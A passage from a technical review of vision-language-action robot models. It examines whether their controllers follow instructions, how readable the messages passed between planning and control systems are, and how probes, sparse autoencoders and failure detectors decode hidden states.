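Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of the action network where the instruction matters. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long suite and altered the instruction in five ways, using a synonym, a more general word, the opposite direction, an object absent from the scene, or no words. They then estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the model's error, and checked some estimates by replacing hidden states.

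In GR00T N1.7, the effect was strongest in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. The action network attends to the text tokens in only one layer out of four. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, so the action network hardly distinguished a harmless rewording from an impossible request.

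The results for π0.5 are less certain, because the estimates hardly correlated with the direct checks (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7). Because the study compares every prediction with the original recording, it can show that the words influence the action, but not that the robot would do the right thing if the wording changed.

### How LangForce trains against the shortcut

*LangForce* tries to make existing recordings teach a robot to use the instruction. Its design has five parts:

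1. The VLM's vocabulary gains 64 new tokens, called queries. The action network receives only their hidden states, so everything it learns about the scene and the instruction has to pass through them.
2. In one branch of training, the order of the input is image, instruction, queries. Tokens in this VLM can attend only to earlier tokens, so the queries can draw on both the image and the words. The action network learns to predict the recorded movement from them.
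3. In the other branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries now have access only to the image. The action network learns from these too, but a stop-gradient keeps this loss from teaching the VLM the shortcut.
4. A further term is meant to reward actions that depend on the instruction. With *H* for the queries' hidden states in the vision-only branch, it is R = log p(ℓ | v, H) − sg[log p(ℓ | v)]. It is high when *H* makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does.
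5. Training minimises 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_vision − 0.1 R, where the first two terms are the flow-matching losses of the two branches. The robot uses only the branch with both inputs, so the second branch adds no delay.

The reward term does not match its stated purpose well. In the vision-only branch, the VLM computes *H* from the image, so *H* can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. The stop-gradient also makes the second part of the term a constant, so the term only trains the VLM in ordinary next-word prediction on the instruction. That training may still help by preserving the VLM's language ability. In a sample conversation, the trained model still solved a mathematics problem in words, while the baseline produced gibberish.

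The model did improve. These are its results beside those of the same architecture without the queries or the second branch:

| Test | Baseline | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Simulated GR-1, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real arm, four kinds of vegetable | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real arm, block in an unseen colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

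Adding only the queries raised the SimplerEnv score to 57.5%, so most of that gain came from the new training method. The vegetable test is the most relevant to instruction following because the recordings for all four vegetables came from the same scene.

### When a readable message has no effect

A controller that receives instructions in words may not follow them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected failed attempts by five models, including LangForce, and had a VLM write a correction for each. They reran each attempt with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with only new random noise. Across the three general-purpose models, 12.8% of reruns succeeded with the correction, 11.8% with the reversed advice and 28.2% with new noise alone. LangForce's success rates, in the same order, were 6.0%, 1.2% and 9.5%, with 84 reruns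 per condition.

Park and colleagues also built a dual-system setup where a vision-language model observed the robot and regularly wrote the next step. In this setup, LangForce's success rate fell from 73.6% to 56.9%. Its training may help it choose the right task, but did not enable it to use advice about how to do the task.

The fast system may follow instructions poorly mainly because each training recording usually has one sentence for the whole task. When robots were given corrections that called for opposite directions, their movements differed in the right direction about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. After training with a separate sentence for each part of the movement, the figure was about 84%. Even these models failed a test in which only the instruction revealed which side of an invisible barrier was open. Every successful attempt went over the barrier instead of using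 the open side.

The same problem limits what an observer could learn from a latent, even with a perfect decoder. In more than half of the attempts in NVIDIA's fruit test, an observer who relied on the instruction correctly decoded from GR00T N1's latent would have been wrong about the robot's target. Grant and colleagues identified the prompt type from hidden states with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour barely depended on it.

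Such a display would be least reliable when someone makes an unusual request in a familiar room, which is also when people have the most reason to check it. Before relying on one, engineers would need to confirm that the robot's target changes when only the instruction changes.

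## What people lose when the message is not in words

A person can give Helix a command in ordinary words but can't check what its slow system then passes to the fast one. The vector lacks legibility, which is the degree to which a person can read the robot's instruction from the message itself. Legibility is easy to confuse with some neighbouring properties:

- Interpretability means that a person can recover the content with tools. If an engineer trains a small network to turn a latent into the word "cup", the latent is interpretable to that extent, but still not legible.
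- Faithfulness means that the reading matches what drives the behaviour. A screen that shows "cup" is unfaithful if the arm is heading for the kettle, or if the arm would head for the cup whatever the message was.
- Predictability means that people can anticipate what the robot will do, with or without a message. A robot that can only fold towels is predictable even if nobody can read its latent.

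People can't read the latent vector that the controller receives. They can read any reasoning the model displays as text, but that text may be a by-product. In Yang and colleagues' model, for example, the fast system doesn't use the written reasoning.

### Uses of a readable message

A readable message could let someone stop a bad plan before the robot moves. If "put the plate on the stove" appears on a screen, a person who reads it in time can press the stop button. Helix replaces its vector several times a second, and nobody could read sentences at that rate. For a person to review them, the messages would have to change more slowly, or the robot would have to wait for approval. Software could read the messages faster and, for instance, block any command that mentions the stove.

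A written command also helps engineers find which half of the system failed. Suppose the user asks for the red cup and the robot picks up the blue one. If the written command was "pick up the blue cup", the slow system made the mistake, and if it was "pick up the red cup", the fast system did. When the slow system sends a latent vector instead, engineers can't read the command, and the movement alone doesn't show which system failed.

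Correcting the robot mid-task depends less on being able to read the message, because Helix's users can change the command they typed, such as "pick up the red cup". But they can't check whether the slow system understood the change, and they can't replace its message with their own, because nobody can write a suitable vector by hand.

Investigators need a record after an accident, and latents are easy to store. A latent of 512 16-bit numbers, saved eight times a second, takes up about 29 megabytes an hour. An engineer who also had the weights, the sensor data and the random noise could rerun the fast system and reproduce the movement, which a log of sentences alone would not allow. But an injured person or an insurer could not learn from the saved latents what the slow system had instructed, and the file would be of little use to anyone without the same version of the model.

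### The argument against latents

Wei and colleagues make the charge directly. They write that dual-system models such as OpenHelix communicate through "black-box" vectors, which leave the flow of information between the two systems opaque. As an argument for readable messages, this needs four premises:

1. The message determines what the robot does.
2. People can't read a latent.
3. People need to read the message for the uses above.
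4. A readable message would control the robot about as well.

The first premise often fails in familiar scenes, where many fast systems ignore the instruction. The second is true of the raw numbers, although tools can recover some of their content. The third is strongest when applied to diagnosing failures and keeping records that outsiders can use. The fourth is unsettled, because no experiment has changed only the form of the message.

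Wei and colleagues instead use a sequence of coarse movements, which people can read only to a limited extent. An engineer can see that the arm will go left and down, but if two cups stand side by side, the movements may not show which one it is reaching for. Wei and colleagues also object to text, arguing that a controller would have to translate the words into movement, which is harder than refining a rough movement into a precise one.

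In *Fast and Accurate*, the two networks exchange only actions, and a small switching module chooses which of them controls the robot. If something went wrong, people could use a log of the module's choices to see which network was in control. They could learn little from the log about why the module chose that network, because it decides from the robot's own state, without camera images.

### Written commands in Hi Robot

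*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter et al., 2025) connects two VLMs of about 3 billion parameters through text. The upper one receives the camera images and the user's request, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower one, π0, receives this command instead of the request, along with its own images. The upper model runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. When a user said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down.

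The upper model can also answer the user aloud. The software removes this reply from the command before π0 receives it, so the sentence the user hears isn't the one that drives the arm. The two could disagree, but both are in words, and anyone with access to the log can compare them.

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 attempts per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each written command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's commands were on average more than 40% more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model not trained on the robot's data. GPT-4o's errors, such as the command "pick up bermuda triangle", were easy to spot in the text. For π0 alone, which writes no commands, the evaluator had to guess the robot's intention from its movements.

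In another test, a human expert wrote the commands, and π0 carried them out almost without fault. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the upper model. This test is possible only because a person can write the commands. Researchers could not put a human expert in the place of Helix's S2, because S2 sends a latent vector instead of words.

### Subtasks and pictures in the π models

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use a single model for both steps. It first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces an action chunk. With *o* for the observation, ℓ for the user's request, ℓ̂ for the written subtask and *a* for the actions, they describe the model as

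p(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, ℓ̂) · p(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The request can then affect the movement only through the subtask. However, the paper's training loss lists the request, ℓ, among the action expert's inputs, so the separation may be less strict in practice. The subtask step uses four cameras and the action step uses only three, without the rear one, so anything only the rear camera shows has to reach the arm in words.

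A person can read the robot's subtasks as it works and notice, for example, that it keeps opening and closing the same drawer, one of the errors Black and colleagues report. But the action expert also uses the VLM's keys and values at every layer, which are not in words.

In their comparison, the full model outperformed every other version, including one in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best version was trained to write subtasks but wrote none while the robot was running. A version never trained to write them did much worse. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on subtasks, and the robot can perform well without producing any text for people to read. Each version had only ten attempts per task.

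*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with a much longer readable message. The message can include the task, the current subtask, a target duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates these pictures at least every four seconds. A picture can show how to grip the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. This weakens the claim that only a latent can convey such detail, although a picture is slower to produce.

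π0.7 also follows instructions that contradict its training data better than earlier versions did. Ai and colleagues asked it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of its recordings, and it did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. In another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the pictures were critical to success.

The readable interface also gave Ai and colleagues a new way to teach the robot. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with commands such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a model to give such commands itself. Across five new tasks, the robot did about as well on its own as with live coaching, and nobody had to record new movements by remote control.

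When there is more than one readable message, it is harder to know which one matters. Ai and colleagues note that with a picture of the goal, the model mainly has to work out which movement leads from the current image to the goal image. They also left out the written subtask in 30% of the training examples that had pictures. If the picture and the written subtask disagree, the arm may well follow the picture, which could mislead a person who reads only the subtask. The action expert can also attend to all the VLM's hidden states.

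### Written thinking in Gemini Robotics 1.5

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system with two layers of text. A planning model breaks a request into instructions, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and sends them to an action model. Before it moves, the action model can write its own thoughts, including the next step and a description of the motion, such as the left arm moving forward. In one example, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand.

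The robot made more progress on multi-step tasks when the action model wrote its thoughts first. On eight longer tasks, the action model with thinking reached at most 44% progress by itself, while the system with the planner often came close to 80%. The team also divided failures by cause and compared its planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Robotics planner |
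|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed at the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Sorting failures this way requires knowing what instruction the action model received. The categories are not entirely separate. Both systems used the same action model, but its failures fell from 13% to 9% with the better planner. The difference could be due to chance, or clearer instructions may have been easier to carry out.

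*Gemini Robotics 1.5* claims that written thoughts let people inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps. The evidence is qualitative, mainly example runs. Comparing the robot's performance with thinking on and off shows that writing thoughts helps it, but not that each movement follows from the sentence before it. Researchers could test that by changing "left hand" to "right hand" in a thought and seeing which hand moves.

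Google DeepMind has kept its planner and action models separate. Hansen and Xu (2026) presented the next planner in July 2026 in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. 钟 (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Robotics 2发布* that the planner assigns instructions to two action models, one for the whole body and one for grippers and hands. A newer action model followed in November, and Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

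| System | What a person can read | What a person can change | What still passes as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | Commands and spoken replies | The request or the command | π0's keys and values |
| π0.5 | The current subtask | The request or the subtask | The VLM's keys and values |
| π0.7 | Subtask, goal pictures and settings | Any of these | The VLM's hidden states |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Plan, instructions and thoughts | The request, through dialogue | The action model's internal features |

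### Replies from the other side

Defenders of latents can answer that text gives a false sense of control. A robot may write a sensible plan and act on something else. π0.5's good performance without written subtasks suggests this is possible. The fast system may also ignore a command, as Park and colleagues found with written corrections. But in Hi Robot, π0 responded almost perfectly to a human expert, which shows that a controller can follow words closely when its training recordings have a label for every short step. Text also makes these failures easier to detect, because a researcher can change one word and see whether the arm moves differently.

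Another reply is that engineers should check the actions instead of the message. A safety controller can slow any movement above a set speed, stop the arm when a contact force is too high, and reject a path that would hit something. These checks work whatever the latent contains, and they would also work if the message were a misleading sentence. Research robots don't always have them. π0.5 sends its targets to simple motor controllers with no collision detection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* mentions collision avoidance and industrial safety standards but gives no limits for speed or force.

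Physical limits also can't detect a gentle movement that causes harm. In one of Google DeepMind's test tasks, the planner has to look up which foods are suitable for someone with a nut allergy. A robot that slowly hands over the wrong snack breaks no limit on speed or force. To catch that error, a person or program needs information about what the robot is about to do and why it matters. According to 钟, Google DeepMind now has a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether commands to a robot would lead to harmful results. A written command can go straight into such a check, but a latent would need decoding first.

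### When LCB's sentence and vector disagree

LCB produces both a sentence and a latent vector, so a person may mistake the sentence for the robot's instruction. Suppose its VLM, LLaVA, writes "I will move the blue cube" and ends with the ACT token. The controller receives only the vector, so if the vector specifies the red star, the arm will go to the red star while the screen still shows "blue cube".

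The ACT token comes after the sentence, so its hidden state can draw on the words "blue cube". This probably matters most for indirect requests, such as one for the block nearest a corner, because the sentence already names the right block. But the token can also attend directly to the image and the request. Some of the training replies in *From LLMs to Actions* are little more than "Sure" and the ACT token, so LLaVA must also learn to produce a suitable vector when no sentence names the block.

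The training data provide another link, since the description in the reply and the recorded movement belong to the same task. The CLIP loss strengthens this link. (The paper prints this loss as the cosine similarity itself, which training would reduce, so the code presumably reverses the sign.) However, the loss compares the vector with the correct description, not with what LLaVA writes. The description and LLaVA's sentence normally match in training, but when the robot is running, LLaVA can write something wrong, and nothing compares its sentence with the vector.

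*From LLMs to Actions* treats this separation as an advantage because it makes fine-tuning more flexible. The experiments measure the robot's success rate but not how often it does what the sentence describes.

Frequent agreement between the sentence and the movement is weak evidence that the sentence guided the vector. If LLaVA names the right block in 95% of attempts and the arm goes to the right block in 80%, both would be right in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of attempts even if their errors were unrelated. The attempts in which LLaVA names the wrong block are more informative. If the arm still goes to the right block, the vector did not get its target from the sentence. If the arm goes to the wrong block that LLaVA named, the sentence may have guided the vector, or LLaVA may have misread the image and passed the same mistake to both the sentence and the vector.

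Editing the sentence would separate these explanations. A researcher could replace "blue cube" with "green star" in LLaVA's reply, recompute the ACT token's hidden state and run the controller with the new vector. If the arm still goes to the blue cube, the sentence is only a commentary. If it goes to the green star, the sentence can steer the vector, at least for that request. The robot might also behave erratically, because the edited reply contradicts the request and replies in the training examples don't. A second edit that rewords "blue cube" without changing its meaning would show how much of the change comes from the unfamiliar text.

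## Decoding and probing the latent

Researchers have three main ways to recover some of the content of a latent, which people can't read directly. They can look up the words in the VLM's vocabulary that are closest to it, train a simple model called a linear probe to predict a known fact from the latent's numbers, or use a sparse autoencoder to split those numbers into features that people can try to name. These methods show what information a hidden state holds, but not whether the robot uses it. Researchers have mostly applied them to the layers around the latent, and rarely to the latent itself.

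### Nearest words

A VLM picks its next word by comparing its last-layer hidden state *h* with a stored vector *u_w* for each word *w* in its vocabulary:

p(w) = softmax(u_w · h)

To decode an ACT token, a researcher makes the same comparison with the token's hidden state and lists the highest-scoring words. This method requires no training.

Matching a latent to words in the vocabulary gives an answer for any vector, including random noise, so a list of sensible words means little unless other vectors produce different lists. The vocabulary has no word for a wrist angle of 37 degrees, so the method is likely to miss precise positions. If training adjusts the VLM to suit the controller, the latent can also drift away from the word vectors, because the controller can use a latent that doesn't resemble any word. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make the related objection in *Event-Grounded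 Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that a vocabulary is a less natural guide to a VLA's hidden states than to a chatbot's, because a VLA outputs movements.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison inside the network, for the feed-forward layers of π0 and OpenVLA, which process each token separately. They found vectors that correspond to the speed and direction of movement, and used them to change the robot's behaviour, which confirmed the link.

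Grant and colleagues used word comparisons to label the 16,384 feed-forward neurons in the last layer of π0.5's VLM. They linked 40.3% to motion verbs, 18.2% to the gripper, 17.7% to objects, 13.6% to directions and 7.0% to spatial relations. These groups cover 97% of the neurons, which suggests that almost any neuron would have matched something on the word list. The labels also can't explain what the robot does, because π0.5 discards the final output of its VLM, as Jin and colleagues note. From the last layer, the action expert uses only the keys and values, which the VLM computes before these neurons run.

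### OpenHelix's ACT token

Cui and colleagues decoded OpenHelix's latent after finding that the frequency of the VLM's updates to it made little difference. In their illustrated example, a blue block moves left during the attempt. At several steps, they listed the ten words closest to the ACT token's latent and compared the scores of spatial words such as "left" and "right".

The words closest to the latent included the object, spatial relation and action named in the instruction, along with some noise. "Right" scored higher than "left" whichever way the arm moved, and the relative scores of the spatial words hardly changed over time. Cui and colleagues conclude that the latent mainly summarises the instruction and is largely insensitive to changes in the camera image.

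This is the most direct reading of a passed latent so far, but it covers one model and one illustrated scene. The ACT token comes right after the instruction, so words from the instruction might appear near its hidden state even without training. Decoding an untrained token in the same position would show how much the training added.

The evidence that the latent does not depend on the scene is weaker. Cui and colleagues suggest that "right" scores highly because it can also mean "correct". If so, its score is a poor measure of direction, and a constant score doesn't show that the latent lacks the block's position. OpenHelix also performed much worse when its VLM received no image, so the latent depends on the image in a way the nearest words did not show.

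The list of words may also include content the controller never receives. Word vectors in LLaVA, OpenHelix's VLM, have 4,096 numbers, so the comparison presumably used the hidden state before its projection to 512 numbers. This linear projection discards at least 3,584 independent directions, and a word could score highly because of them. The experiment also came before OpenHelix's auxiliary task of predicting movements from the latent, so it doesn't describe the final model.

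### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tests for one property at a time, such as the position of a block. The researcher runs the robot many times and saves the hidden state *hᵢ* at each step together with the true value *yᵢ*, which a simulator can supply. Training then finds the weights *W* and offset *b* that minimise

Σᵢ ‖ W hᵢ + b − yᵢ ‖² + λ ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, and *λ* sets its strength. For a category, such as which of ten tasks the robot is doing, the probe outputs a score for each option instead. The researcher then tests the probe on attempts that it did not train on. The usual measure for numerical properties is

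R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

where *ŷᵢ* is the probe's prediction and *ȳ* is the average of the true values. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can find patterns that have little to do with how the model works. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher gives every object an arbitrary label, such as a random number, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels played no part in the model's training, so a high score means that the probe has memorised each object's label. The gap between the real and control scores is better evidence than the real score alone.

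Control tasks don't rule out a probe's use of indirect clues. In LIBERO, objects are in nearly the same places each time the robot does a given task, so a probe that recognises the task can predict where the bowl is. Grant and colleagues predicted the length of an attempt from OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states, with an average R² of 0.87. The model probably doesn't calculate this length. Tasks have typical lengths, so recognising the task would be enough to predict how long an attempt takes.

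A probe can also miss information that the network stores in a form a weighted sum can't extract.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Suppose a probe reads a property along the direction *d* in the hidden state. Moving the hidden state a small distance *δ* in that direction changes the robot's action *a* by about

δ · (∂a/∂h) d

A probe can accurately decode a property from the hidden state *h* even if the later layers don't respond to the direction it reads. In that case, changing *h* along that direction has no effect on the action *a*. Researchers can measure how *h* affects *a* only by changing *h*, which the next section covers.

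Grant and colleagues report that, in their tests with altered prompts, a probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes language input. Yet one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, did almost as well on LIBERO's Object tasks without an instruction as with one.

The 99% is also less impressive than it sounds. An empty prompt and a full sentence differ in length, so a probe can tell some of the types apart without any information about the requested object. Their table of results gives a figure for prompt type only for π0.5:

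| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, VLM | Type of prompt | 99.3% correct |
| π0.5, action expert | State of the robot | R² of 0.45 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Which task | 97.7% to 100% correct |
| GR00T N1.5, all layers | Which task | 100% correct |
| SmolVLA, action expert | State of the robot | 0.58 of the reference score |
| SmolVLA, VLM | State of the robot | 0.13 of the reference score |

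Probes of π0.5's VLM identified the type of prompt much more accurately than the goal of the task. Accuracy for the goal rose from 56.4% at the first layer to 76.4% at the 14th, then fell to 68.9% at the last. A display based on the best goal probe would show the wrong goal about a quarter of the time.

### Goals in the VLM, positions in the expert

In SmolVLA, the probe recovered the robot's state about 4.5 times better from the action expert than from the VLM (0.58 against 0.13). Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the VLM encodes the goal and the expert encodes the positions and movements. If this is right, someone who decodes only the VLM's message could learn what the robot is supposed to do but much less about how it will move.

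The measurement may exaggerate the difference. For most of their SmolVLA experiments, Grant and colleagues used only what the feed-forward part of each layer adds to the hidden state, because the model's code made the full state hard to access. If the probes used the same recordings, they may have missed information about the robot's state that the VLM carries forward from earlier layers.

The evidence about goals comes from a different model, π0.5. The reported gap of 14 percentage points is between the VLM's best layer and the expert's last layer. The gap is 10 points between their best layers (76.4% against 66.4%) and 6 points between their last layers (68.9% against 62.6%). The expert therefore also holds much of the information about the goal, as expected if the VLM has passed it on.

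### World-model structure in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues used linear probes to recover object positions and actions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy, as cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026). *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examines how well linear methods separate action-related features in several VLAs.

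Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the model also represents how the scene is about to change. They argue that finding the present scene in the hidden states would be trivial, since the camera image supplies it. Their probe instead predicts the difference between two embeddings of the scene,

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

where *K* is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They averaged the hidden states over tokens and took them from four of OpenVLA's layers. The data came from 400 LIBERO attempts with 66,931 steps. The probes were either linear or small neural networks, and the linear ones used the sum of the weights' absolute values as the penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

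Molinari and colleagues cite Yonatan Belinkov's warning that a good score may reflect the probe more than the model, so they trained the same kinds of probe on the scene embeddings alone. The best hidden-state probes did better in every suite and at every value of *K*. They also shuffled the labels 100 times for each of the 123 probes (out of 128) with a positive R², and none of the shuffled versions could predict anything.

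The results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that OpenVLA has an internal world model. OpenVLA learned to predict the robot's next movement, and the moving arm causes much of the change in the scene. A probe could predict that change from information about the coming movement, even if the model represents nothing about how objects respond. Giving the baseline probe the robot's next action as well would test this. The comparison also slightly favours the hidden states, because their best score came from a larger set of probes, some of which also received the embeddings.

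OpenVLA is a single network, so none of these probes examined a latent passed between two systems. But DP-VLA and RoboDual both use OpenVLA's hidden states as latents, so the findings are relevant to what such a latent could hold.

### Detecting failure from hidden states

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the robot uses the decoded information. A failure warning system, for example, only needs the hidden states to correlate reliably with failure.

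*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. It reads the hidden states of the final layer, just before the model converts them into actions. In the simpler of two versions, a small network *g* gives each step a score, and the detector adds the scores up:

sₜ = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to t

Here *e_τ* is the hidden state at step *τ*, and *σ* turns the network's output into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the total for failed attempts and lowers it for successful ones. It needs only one label per attempt, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

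The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold that changes over time. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful attempts, so that at most a chosen share of new successes, say 5%, should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee requires the new attempts to resemble those used to set the threshold. Those came from familiar tasks, so the guarantee may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

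In simulation, the simple version averaged 78.0 on tasks that the detector had not trained on, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This means the detector would give a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time. The best alternative method averaged 73.9. On π0 alone, however, drawing ten possible actions and measuring how much they disagreed worked slightly better than the detector (75.2 against 73.3).

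*SAFE* also reports that the hidden states of failing attempts gather in one region, whatever the task. In one example, a robot's hidden states moved into this "failure zone" after it dropped a pot. Grant and colleagues predicted success from GR00T N1.5's hidden states with 96.4% accuracy. For comparison, always predicting success would be right about 84% of the time in the model's ordinary runs.

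A person who sees such an alarm knows that something is probably wrong, but not what the robot is trying to do. The alarm could also fail to go off when the robot smoothly completes the wrong task, unless the training data label such attempts as failures.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties a researcher thinks to test for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from the hidden states without labels. SAEs are useful because networks often represent more properties than a hidden state has dimensions, so each dimension helps encode many properties.

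*Llama Scope* (2024), which applies SAEs to a language model, describes the standard design. An encoder converts the hidden state *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

L = ‖ h − ĥ ‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it favours using few features. The robot studies below replace the second term with a limit on the number of active features, typically 64 per token. They also add a term that reactivates unused features.

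To name a feature, a researcher watches recordings of the moments when it is most active. If the recordings all show the gripper closing, the researcher may call it a grasping feature. Many features have no clear meaning, and others never become active. In Jin and colleagues' SAEs for OpenVLA, only 3% to 8% of the 32,768 features were ever active in the deeper layers they examined.

An SAE may also work only on data similar to its training data. Grant and colleagues trained one on the first layer of X-VLA using LIBERO recordings, and it reconstructed LIBERO hidden states with an R² of 0.99. On recordings of a different simulated robot, the R² fell to 0.34, and for layers halfway through the network it was zero or below.

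### Memorised episodes and general features

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of π0.5's VLM, four layers of its action expert, and OpenVLA. They sorted the features using statistics such as how many episodes each appears in, how often it switches on, and how long it stays on. A feature for grasping switches on briefly in many different episodes, while a memorised feature stays on through long stretches of a few very similar episodes. They labelled a sample of the features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

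Most features were memorised, meaning they represented particular training episodes. Some were general, including two in the VLM's sixth layer that were active when the robot grasped and carried objects. Fine-tuning on small datasets produced more memorised features, while training on the larger DROID dataset or with knowledge insulation produced more general ones. This memorisation fits the finding that VLAs often repeat familiar movements in familiar scenes.

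However, some of the memorisation may come from the SAEs. An SAE trained on a small set of similar episodes can lower its error by giving individual episodes their own features, even if the VLA doesn't treat them separately. Training the SAEs for different VLAs on the same recordings would help separate these causes.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same statistics to compare VLAs with world action models. It argues that probes alone are unsuitable for this comparison because they don't provide a set of features that researchers can reuse across models.

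Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movement instead of the features. Their software marks the key points in the gripper's path and groups them into recurring events, such as grasping and releasing. It then selects features whose strength changes at those events, so researchers don't have to inspect thousands of features by hand. When Jin and colleagues switched off the selected features in OpenVLA, success fell more than when they switched off features chosen in other ways. But the method misses anything that doesn't alter the gripper's path, such as an object slipping, and they say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

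### When a good reconstruction stops the robot

If an SAE captures everything that matters in a layer, the robot should work normally when its reconstruction replaces the original hidden states. Jin and colleagues tested this on LIBERO:

| Layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
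| π0.5 VLM, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The SAEs with the more accurate reconstructions did far more damage. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's action tokens. OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change a token and later steps can make the error worse. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better. The share of variance explained may also be a misleading measure of accuracy. If a few numbers in the hidden state are much larger than the rest, they account for most of the variance, and an SAE can explain 99.9% of it while losing small differences that determine the action.

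Grant and colleagues found a similar problem when they averaged over tokens. π0.5's action expert processes 50 action tokens at a time. One type of SAE encoded each token separately, while another encoded their average and copied the result back to every position:

| Model | Normal success | SAE on separate tokens | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
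| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5 almost stopped working, although the SAE's reconstruction error was at most 5% of the variance. That error probably describes how well the SAE rebuilt the average, which lacks the differences between the 50 tokens. Grant and colleagues say that without those differences, nobody can tell whether the robot is approaching an object, handling it or finishing.

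SmolVLA's result is weak evidence that averaging is harmless in that model, because the SAE replaced only the feed-forward contribution and left the rest of the hidden state intact. The damage also depends on how researchers insert the SAE's output. In small tests on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, success rates largely recovered when they kept the original hidden states and added only the SAE's changes. But this method preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture, so it is a poor test of the SAE's accuracy.

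Averaging over tokens can also remove the instruction. In X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, it lost most of the signal that specifies the goal when applied in the language layers, though it did little harm on the action side. Latents that condense many hidden states into one, as HiRT's does, carry the same risk. However, HiRT trains its networks with the condensed vector, so they can learn to keep what the controller needs.

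### Which studies read the message itself

How much each result reveals about the message between the two systems depends on where the researchers looked:

- In OpenHelix, Cui and colleagues decoded the ACT-token latent, probably one step before its projection.
- In GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues probed all layers, including the last one before the diffusion transformer. Its hidden states are the message.
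- In π0.5, researchers read VLM hidden states, from which the next layer computes the keys and values that make up the message. Readings of the action expert come from inside the fast system.
- In OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, one network does everything, so there is no message to read.
- *SAFE* reads the final layer, after any message has had its effect.

A probe identified GR00T N1.5's task with 100% accuracy from the latent that the reasoning system actually passes to the control system. But that latent also contains information from the camera images, and outside the Goal suite the scene often reveals the task, so the probe may have succeeded without using any information from the instruction.

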